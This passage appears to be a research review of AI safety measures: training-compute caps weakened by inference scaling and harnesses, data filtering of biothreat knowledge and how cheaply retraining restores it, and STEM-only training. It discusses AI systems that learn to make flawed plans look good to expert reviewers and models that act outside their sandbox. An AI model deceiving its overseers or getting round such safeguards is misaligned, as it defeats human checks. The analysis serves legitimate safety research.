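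Games give the cleanest measurement. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, could choose a move directly or use the same network to guide a search through thousands of continuations. According to Ord, the trained network was rated 3,055 without search, which is about professional level, and 5,185 with it. By the standard rating formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it. Search works unusually well in Go because the game has exact rules and a clear winner.

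Programming contests are a little closer to ordinary work. Davidson and colleagues calculate from DeepMind's results with AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, that a model with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Each attempt by the smaller model took about a thirtieth of the compute, so making a thousand times as many attempts used only about 33 times as much compute per problem.

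Ord thinks this exchange threatens any rule based on training compute. In an earlier version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he argued that it could derail such rules, but he later softened the claim to "potentially undermine". In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference. The MIRI draft caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and Aguirre's proposal caps it at 10²⁷, so inference could make up the whole difference between the two.

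*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written as part of a fellowship at MIRI, checked this against published test scores. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens of inference to score 70% on the doctoral-level science questions, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. These counts differ by a factor of about 14, although the post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25.

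Even at the higher rate, replacing three orders of magnitude of training would take 4.2 orders of magnitude of inference, or about 16,000 times as much, which is close to Ord's 10,000. The main disagreement is about whether inference can keep replacing training over that range. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, and that models with more training did better with the same number of tokens. This is good evidence against unlimited substitution, though the comparison mixes models of different ages, so newer methods may explain part of the advantage.

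Ord accepts that performance levels off but notes that companies are working to move the plateau. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla also found that the token budget at which scores peaked has generally grown. A margin based on today's plateau could therefore be too small for the same model in two years.

A developer can also train the gains from extra inference into the model's parameters. The developer lets the model reason at length, trains it to give the resulting answers immediately, and repeats the process with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and within 36 hours it was better than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any laboratory do this successfully with language models, and he thought it might stall quickly. Inference has become cheaper,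 though, and Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used set of tests falls about 73-fold a year. To cover this process, a training cap would have to count the operations spent producing the answers, as it would for distillation.

### Tools, memory and surrounding software

A harness is the software around a model that selects the model's input, stores its notes, runs its tools and returns the results. Changing the harness does not change the model's parameters and uses no training compute.

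In September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions and that people can solve. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness used OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

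| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the standard one by 34 points. The best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model didn't have to keep redoing work.

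Other models have shown similar jumps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of the same two features on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a larger jump for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but that is a software vendor's report on its own product.

A regulator who tested Astra only in the standard harness would have recorded 62.7% for a model that could already score 99.9%. That gap matters for a tripwire even if, as one could argue, OpenAI's harness merely kept the reasoning that the standard harness discarded. Still, these games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize stresses, so nobody should expect a better harness to produce the same jump in running a laboratory or a company.

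The model can even write some of the software itself, so a developer doesn't have to foresee every tool a task needs. In a third setup, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against what happened.

Tools also supply knowledge. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a calendar and a search engine. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. The extra tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training. A search engine can also return facts that a developer has removed from the training text.

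A capped model well below the frontier might gain much less than Astra did from the same software, which is somewhat reassuring. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and step-by-step reasoning also tends to help larger models more.

### How large a safety margin?

The natural reply is to set the cap low enough to leave room for later additions. If an unaided model becomes dangerous at some amount of training compute, and additions are worth at most a factor of G, then

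$$C_{\text{cap}} = \frac{C_{\text{danger}}}{G}$$

Nobody knows either number on the right. Suppose that danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP and that the gains above are accurate, at 10 for reasoning, 100 for mass sampling and 20 for tools. If the gains overlap completely, G is the largest of them, 100, and the cap is 10²³ FLOP. With Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, that allows a model with about 29 billion parameters. If the gains multiply, G is 20,000, the cap is 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the model has about 2 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues suspect that additions bring diminishing returns when combined, which suggests that G is below the product. But some of these figures are lower bounds, and none includes methods not yet invented.

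A developer can reduce the uncertainty by starting from a system that already has the best additions. The MIRI cap is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a smaller margin than any of the gains above. That margin is defensible because people were already using models of that size with reasoning and tools, so it has to cover only later additions. To estimate their effect, researchers could take a model from a few years ago, add everything invented since, and measure how much it gains per year. The past rate might still be a poor guide. Scher and colleagues worry that a discovery that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning could arrive with little warning. Better training methods would also use up a fixed margin, because they make models trained under the same compute cap more capable.

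Test scores can also include a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and treated the danger threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. The one-in-ten rule makes sense because, with a reliable checker and independent attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. But a model that succeeds 1% of the time would not pass the task, and it reaches the same 90% with about 230 attempts. One in ten is therefore not a cautious standard for checkable tasks, where attempts are easy to repeat.

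How much capability a safety margin takes from legitimate users depends on the task. They can add reasoning and tools too, so on tasks that gain as much from these as the dangerous task does, they can get close to the level the developer considers safe. On tasks that gain nothing, they get only what a model with a hundredth or a twenty-thousandth of the training compute can do, so a novelist would lose more than a mathematician. The developer has to set the margin by whichever dangerous task gains most, which holds legitimate users further below the safe level on tasks that gain less.

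A company that keeps its model's parameters private can instead watch how customers use the model and block dangerous additions as they appear. Davidson and colleagues think this would reduce the need for a large margin. Nobody can do this once a model's parameters are public.

### Capping computation at the time of use

Some proposals limit inference directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements and lists caps on processing speed of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The higher cap, which is Aguirre's, equals about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. A model with 91 billion parameters, the size that best uses the MIRI draft's training cap, needs about 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it could write about 550 million tokens per second under Aguirre's cap. This limits the total work of an enormous number of AI systems, but hardly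 limits how long one of them can think about a single problem.

Ord observes that if a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given ability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A speed cap could therefore slow a project that needs thousands of AI researchers working at once.

A much lower cap would restrict work on individual problems too, but it would be hard to enforce. Training works best with chips in one place, whereas inference is easy to spread over many sites, even when the cables between them are too slow for training. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. That many H100s can perform roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the lower of the two speed caps is already at the edge of what satellites can detect. They also note that hundreds of thousands to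 millions of AI chips have no known owner.

Ord suggests keeping training thresholds but adding a lower one for models that developers have tuned for long reasoning, for example 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. He concedes that this would make the threshold less clear-cut. Regulators could also test what a model can do with a large inference budget and apply the rules based on the results. Both ideas restrict the model before release, when its developer can still withhold it. After release, a person seeking help with a weapon may need only one good answer, and any cap loose enough for ordinary business leaves plenty of computation to produce it.

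## Removing dangerous subjects from the training text

Data filtering is more selective than a compute cap, which limits everything a model learns, including harmless skills. The developer removes chosen material from the training text, then trains as usual on the rest. The developer hopes to get a model that drafts contracts and debugs programs as well as any other of its size but has learned nothing about making a pathogen spread.

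### From a subject to a filter

The developer first separates a forget domain, which is the subject the model shouldn't learn, from a retain domain, which is everything it should still learn. The work then goes in four steps:

1. Label the text. A program marks each piece as belonging to one domain or the other. It may look for keywords, or it may be a classifier, a small model trained on examples that people or larger models have labelled.
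2. Remove the marked text, or mask it so that the model gets no training on it.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what is left, and an otherwise identical one on all the text.
4. Test both models on both domains. The filter has worked if the filtered model does much worse on the forget domain and no worse on the retain domain.

Starting from scratch distinguishes filtering from unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

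Most of the difficulty is in step 1. A filter's recall is the share of forget-domain text that it catches, and its precision is the share of the text it catches that belongs to the forget domain. A stricter filter usually has higher recall but lower precision, so it also removes more harmless text.

### Biology without the dangerous parts

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) filtered the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters to remove "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, covers such facts.

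To build the keyword list, a larger language model extracted specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on these subjects and then checked its own choices, which left 6,178 terms. The list flagged any document containing at least two of them. It had a recall of 98% but a precision of 44% on a hard set of test documents, which included many harmless web pages that the list had already flagged. Precision was probably low because some of the terms, such as "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "inactivated vaccine", also appear in harmless documents. A classifier could then read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training text. Building both stages and running them on all the text took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

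The strong filter used only the keyword list and deleted 8.42% of the documents in the main training text, about 35 million out of 410 million. The weak filter also used only the keyword list for the first 500 billion tokens, then added the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more science and worked questions. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on a little of the text more than once.

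| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on the threat questions. Both filtered models scored close to that when they had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the other options. When they could compare the options, they scored 9 or 10 points above guessing. Some of that gap may reflect test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, and O'Brien and colleagues had already discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

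They report no loss of unrelated ability. The strong filter lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 points, but that test includes some biology, and the weakly filtered model had a higher average than the unfiltered one. With only one model for each filter, differences of this size could be noise.

The filter probably removed more harmless text than it needed to. Another version deleted a flagged document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be proxy material. That version removed 0.94% of the main training text, about a ninth as much, but it would also have let more of the forget domain through. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

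The researchers also tried to misinform the filtered models by adding documents full of false biology to the training text. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on the threat questions. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

Filtering failed most clearly when they supplied the missing facts. They wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer alone but trivial with the abstract of a particular paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. The filter had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use a technical passage.

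O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the harmful material, so can the person using the model, and the model then adds little. This argument is reasonable for a 6.9-billion-parameter model that copies an answer out of an abstract, but less so for a system that can read a thousand papers and work out how they fit together.

A second safeguard, circuit-breaking, partly filled this gap. It is further training that scrambles a finished model's internal response to text on the dangerous subject. Models trained this way mostly failed the questions even when given the abstract. No safeguard tested withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract.

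This failure can be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private. The company could give vetted researchers access to a filtered model along with a database of the missing material, and give everyone else access to the model alone.

### Tokens instead of documents

Deleting a whole document because of two words wastes a lot of good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any really dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Biology, a closely related subject, was in the retain domain, which the filter should leave alone.

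Labelling single tokens is awkward because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which can be described in words, and picked out 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. This took too much compute to run on the whole training text, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier that takes in the context on both sides of each token.

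In the simpler method, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training on predicting them. If m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the training loss becomes

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and a better guess at a medical word earns nothing. The stricter method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it at all.

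They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. Take a filtered model and find the unfiltered model that has the same loss on medical text. Then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute used to train the unfiltered model}}$$

For the largest models, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, and document filtering gave about 30-fold. These models had a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. With token removal, the model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. Filtering thus has an effect similar to a severe compute cap on one subject only.

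Loss overstates this method's effect, though, because loss masking directly removes the incentive to predict medical words. A model might predict them badly and still understand some medicine. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the largest models on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. The filtered models scored near chance on both.

They also asked the models common health questions from online searches and had another language model grade the answers. According to their main text, the token-filtered models' answers were 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's. The chart caption instead gives "up to" 20 times for correctness and 3 times for relevance and coherence. The "up to" may refer only to the stricter method, but they don't explain the difference, so one can safely conclude only that the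 answers were at least ten times less correct. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The reported results for biology are similarly inconsistent. The main text reports no noticeable loss on any retain subject, while a caption reports a slight reduction in biology and none in subjects further from medicine. A small loss in biology is to be expected, since no classifier can separate it cleanly from medicine.

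Filtering tokens was more precise than filtering whole documents. In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. For any given loss of ability in medicine, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

The filter's effect, measured as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, also grew with model size. This is encouraging because a fixed compute cap limits capability less over time. But filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, only more slowly than unfiltered ones, so a filter of this kind does not put a ceiling on capability.

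### How long the ignorance lasts

Knowledge removed by unlearning comes back easily. In one case described in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), an unlearning method had lowered a model's score on hazardous biology to 37.4%. After standard fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the score rose to 82.0%, compared with 84.5% for a model that had not undergone unlearning. Filtering holds up better. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia text, the models learned no more about biothreats, whereas circuit-breaking soon stopped working.

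Deliberate retraining on the forget domain is a harder test. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only 0.06% of the models' original training text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is "not a very large amount", and that anyone able to retrain a model for a hundred steps could continue for thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such run at about $50, assuming suitable text is already available. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining that text would be the main obstacle. The WMDP tests and datasets, which are only a harmless proxy, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

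Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, to match an unfiltered model's medical loss. Unlearning weakened even faster as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as an unlearned model, while one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

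Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. As in medicine, filtering hurt larger models more on the removed subject and barely affected their performance on other proteins. Retraining restored nearly all of the lost performance, but larger models needed a larger share of their original training to recover. The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

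The two results may not conflict much. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text. The number of retraining tokens could grow with model size in both studies and still shrink as a share of Rathi and Radford's training text. For a safety margin, the absolute number of retraining tokens is the better guide, and it has been tiny at every model size tested so far.

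One way to raise the cost of retraining is to suppress the subject actively. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text but regularly interrupted training with steps that increased the loss on medical text. At 1 billion parameters, such a model needed over 20 times as many tokens of retraining as one trained only with filtering to match an unfiltered model's medical loss. But 20 times the highest retraining cost that Maiwald and colleagues report is only about $1,600.

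The filter's value depends a good deal on who has the model's parameters. If the developer keeps them private, outsiders can't retrain the model without the developer's help, and the filter's resistance to ordinary fine-tuning may be enough. If the developer publishes them, the filter stops people who lack the skill or data to retrain the model, and delays others by hours or days.

### Learning what nobody stated

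All these experiments restored the missing knowledge by supplying it to the model. A filter could also fail without this, if the model learns the subject from the text that remains.

Some of what remains is text that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, because a few of those documents quoted French phrases. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their own labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, but this somewhat reduced performance everywhere.

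Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the method's critical difficulty is getting good labels at this scale. They propose steering the unwanted knowledge into preselected parameters, which the developer deletes before releasing the model. Once those parameters have begun to specialise in the subject, they should also absorb some of what the model learns from unlabelled examples. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes a related design with removable parts. After the same fine-tuning that brought the unlearned model above back to 82.0%, the model with removable parts ended at 55.0%.

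Perfect labels would not address Bostrom's worry that harmless documents can jointly imply a fact that none of them states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can combine such evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between well-known cities and a place called, for example, "City 50337". The place was Paris, but no training document named it or said anything else about it. They used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that no single statement came close to identifying the place.

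A model was trained on about 5,000 statements of distances for each of five hidden cities, then asked what country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model could not write out its reasoning, but it still answered correctly far more often than chance. In other tasks, models trained only on the results of coin flips could state how biased the coin was, and models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them.

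Performance was unreliable, however, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better on every task that both models attempted, which suggests that the ability grows as models improve.

These results are far from showing that a model could reconstruct a deleted science. The training data had thousands of statements about the hidden city, all of one kind, and the text left around a removed subject won't offer such plentiful and uniform evidence. GPT-3.5 also already knew a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect a new name to a familiar subject, whereas a filter tries to remove the subject itself. The functions and the coins were new to the model, but they were very simple.

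Evidence is mixed on whether filtered models can reconstruct what was removed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* kept plenty of ordinary biology, yet scored near chance when they had no answer options to compare, so they apparently didn't reconstruct much. But that test allowed only immediate answers, and the same restriction hid much of what the models of Abreu and colleagues could work out.

The protein models did recover part of the removed subject. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models predicted the effects of mutations. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196, on a scale where a perfect ranking of the mutations scores 1. The same increase in size improved the score by 0.071, or 36% as much, when the training data contained no proteins labelled as viral. Proteins follow much the same rules in viruses as elsewhere,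 so a model can learn part of virology from the rest of biology. The 95% interval for the 36% figure is wide, from 13% to 60%, and much of the filter's effect came from a single family of viruses.

Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but only up to a point. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the handful of examples the filter misses, or from a few that a search tool supplies. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so their trend can't rule this out for models hundreds of times larger.

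### Subjects and skills

Even if the filter's labels were perfect, nobody could retrain the model, and the model could not infer the missing material, it would lack only one subject. Dangerous generality is ability across many subjects, so to prevent it the developer would have to remove either a great many subjects or the general skills that make a system good at all of them.

Removing many subjects is expensive with the present tools. If ten keyword lists each flagged 8.42% of documents, and overlapped only by chance, they would together delete

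$$1 - (1 - 0.0842)^{10} \approx 0.585$$

or nearly 60% of the training text. A more selective filter could bring this down to a tenth or less. Still, somebody has to think of every subject first, and then find enough labelled examples to train a classifier on it.

General skills are a different kind of target from specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering works on scientific facts but not on behaviour. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is whether the target requires precise knowledge. A model can't guess a particular fact about virology without reading one of the few documents that contain it, but it can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost any text.

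Like rudeness, reasoning and planning can be learned from many kinds of text. Deduction helps a model predict a detective story, and keeping track of what is already in the pan helps it predict a recipe. Similar skills help with legal judgments, repair manuals, chess commentary and quarrels about football. This argument rests on how the training objective works, and none of these experiments tested it. If it is right, a developer could not remove reasoning by deleting documents without deleting nearly everything, which would leave the retain domain almost empty.

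Source code is easy to recognise, so a filter could remove most of it, though this would sacrifice one of the most valuable uses of language models. But much of programming consists of dividing a task into steps and keeping track of what each one changes, and a model could learn to do both from instructions written for people. A capable model with that skill and a programming manual in its prompt might still do a fair amount of programming, just as the filtered biology models could use an abstract on a subject they had never studied.

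Rathi and Radford point out that their filter removes tokens about a subject, whereas ideally it would remove the tokens that most improve a dangerous capability. In medicine these are mostly the same tokens, because medical skill depends so heavily on medical knowledge. For a skill such as planning an experiment, the most influential text might not mention anything dangerous.

Filtering the training text gives less protection as the rest of the model becomes more capable. For a beginner using a moderately capable model, the missing knowledge is a real obstacle, and removing it has very little effect on other users. But a system that can do original research can look the knowledge up or repeat the experiments behind the deleted papers.

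## Training only on science, formal proof or old text

A filter leaves in everything the developer didn't think to remove. A stricter approach is to train the model only on one closed body of material, such as formal mathematics or books printed before 1914. Depending on the material, the model never reads about people, AI or the present day.

### A system that knows nothing about people

Evan Hubinger, lead author on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, had described one version, STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything outside those fields. A model that had never learned how people think, or what they tend to overlook, would have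 much more trouble tricking them.

Two AI safety researchers, Kumar and Garrabrant, had made the general case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns that represents what people want or how they think and behave. Their first argument is that human models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit network and experts examine the plan before anyone builds it. If the AI has no human model, a plan that looks good probably is good, but an AI that has learned what experts like to see may produce a plan that only looks good. They compare such an AI to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

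Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one plan in ten is good and experts approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 5% of the bad ones by mistake, the chance that an approved plan is good is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 67\%$$

If the AI makes its bad plans so appealing that experts approve 60% of them, the chance falls to 14%.

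Leaving out human models doesn't remove this problem entirely. Developers who reject a flawed plan, adjust the system and try again are also selecting for plans that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is much weaker than the selection during training, because it happens far less often.

Their second argument is that if a bug reverses the sign of the objective, a system built to solve puzzles will avoid solutions, while a system built to satisfy human preferences will work against those preferences. They also worry that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer.

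Keeping a system ignorant of people also reduces safety, because the developer has to give up some supervision. If people inspect the system's reasoning during training and correct it, the corrections teach the system what people approve of.

### What the restriction leaves in

Science and engineering include most of the knowledge needed to build weapons. A STEM AI's training text would naturally include the biology that O'Brien and colleagues tried to delete in *Deep Ignorance*. Such a system might be unable to persuade a laboratory technician to break the rules, but a person who wanted a pathogen could persuade the technician and ask the system for the design. The restriction therefore protects better against the system's own schemes than against misuse.

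Hubinger didn't think that a lack of information about people would be enough to make the system safe. He expected the best possible STEM AIs to have goals that put them at odds with humans. He also pointed out that a model considering only things inside its sandbox could still build other models that consider things outside it. He suggested either preventing the model from running any optimisation process of its own or making sure that any such process considered only immediate results. He hoped that either would be easier in a system with no human models.

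Bostrom's doubt about the AI that sees only peptide chemistry applies here too, since an able reasoner can infer a lot from narrow data. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. From a library of proofs, a system could learn which theorems people thought worth proving and how large a step they find obvious. That is far less than it would need to work out which lie a particular engineer would believe. Such information is probably harmless in a weak system, but nobody knows how able a system has to be before it matters.

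A STEM AI couldn't teach or run a company. Hubinger thought this limitation might be acceptable, because advances in areas such as protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything that other kinds of AI produce.

Hubinger was more worried that a STEM AI couldn't help make later AI systems safe. Aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people, which the restriction rules out. A STEM AI could therefore produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build, without making that AI any more likely to be aligned. He suggested directing it towards projects that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but he was unsure whether this would work.

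### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Theorem proving is the purest form of the restriction, because the subject matter is abstract and a proof checker replaces the human judge. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, the best-documented example.

At its centre is a network with 3 billion parameters. It reads the current state of a proof in Lean, meaning the facts established so far and the goals that remain. It then suggests possible next steps, called tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. The training went in stages:

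1. **Pretraining.** The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of publicly available code and mathematics, going over them roughly 50 times.
2. **Imitation.** It learned to copy about 300,000 individual steps from Mathlib, a shared library of proofs that people have written in Lean.
3. **Formalisation.** A specially tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million formal problems.
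4. **Search.** The system took one problem at a time and tried either to prove or to disprove it, exploring a branching tree of tactics with the network as its guide.
5. **Reinforcement.** Lean checked the results. The network trained on the successful proofs and disproofs, the system discarded the failures, and the search began again with the improved network.

Bad translations did little harm in the third stage, because the system can learn from proving or disproving any formal statement, even one that misrepresents the original problem.

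The search gave a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favoured short proofs. When a tactic split a goal into separate parts, only the longest part counted. A split into parts of three and seven steps would therefore score −7, while a split into two parts of five steps would score −5, although both take ten steps in total. This encouraged the network to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

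For the hardest problems, AlphaProof goes on training after it receives the question. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and a copy of the network practises on hundreds of thousands of them alongside the original. Hubert and colleagues tested the system on problems it had not trained on, with increasing amounts of computation on Google's AI chips, called TPUs:

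| Average computation per problem | High-school competitions | Past International Mathematical Olympiads | Putnam (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

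How much general text AlphaProof required depends on whether Gemini counts as part of the system. AlphaProof's own network trained on code and mathematics, although a passage about keeping the test problems out of the training data mentions a broad web corpus. But the project also depended on Gemini, which was trained on text about nearly every subject. Gemini translated the problems and wrote the variants. At the Olympiad it also proposed 500 candidate answers to each question of the form "find all functions", and AlphaProof then had to disprove the wrong ones and prove the right one.

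Without Gemini, the researchers would have had about 3,500 problems formalised by hand, instead of 80 million. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that a narrow network can become excellent at proofs, but it doesn't show that anyone could train one without a general model to prepare the material.

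### General models have overtaken the specialists

Several later systems also do very well in competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to use Lean's tools, solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. However, a system used as a prover was not necessarily trained narrowly. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, is Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.5 with extra tools.

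In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested how far general models can get with very little help. Their software lets a model edit a proof, shows it Lean's error messages, has it summarise what went wrong, and repeats until the proof passes or the budget runs out. With this loop, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all 12 Putnam problems. The hardest cost $81.52, whereas Numina's developers had designed a special procedure for that problem with a budget of $1,000.

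Moalla and colleagues also compared general models with AlphaProof, on 100 formalised research conjectures with known solutions. AlphaProof had solved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, matched that for less than an estimated $0.30 per problem and reached 64 for $4.89. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. On 100 advanced algebra problems, the specialised prover Leanstral 1.5 solved 34, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90.

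A general model may have read an ordinary-language solution to some of these problems, which would give it an advantage that has little to do with reasoning. That can't explain all of its success, because GPT-5.6 Sol also settled eight of the 236 conjectures listed as open that it tried.

None of these studies is a controlled test of restricted training, because none held size, date and computation fixed while changing only the training text. AlphaProof, for example, is older than the models that beat it, and its network is small. Trained provers also still hold the record on some tests. But a developer choosing between existing systems would usually do better with a general one, even if all the work is formal proof.

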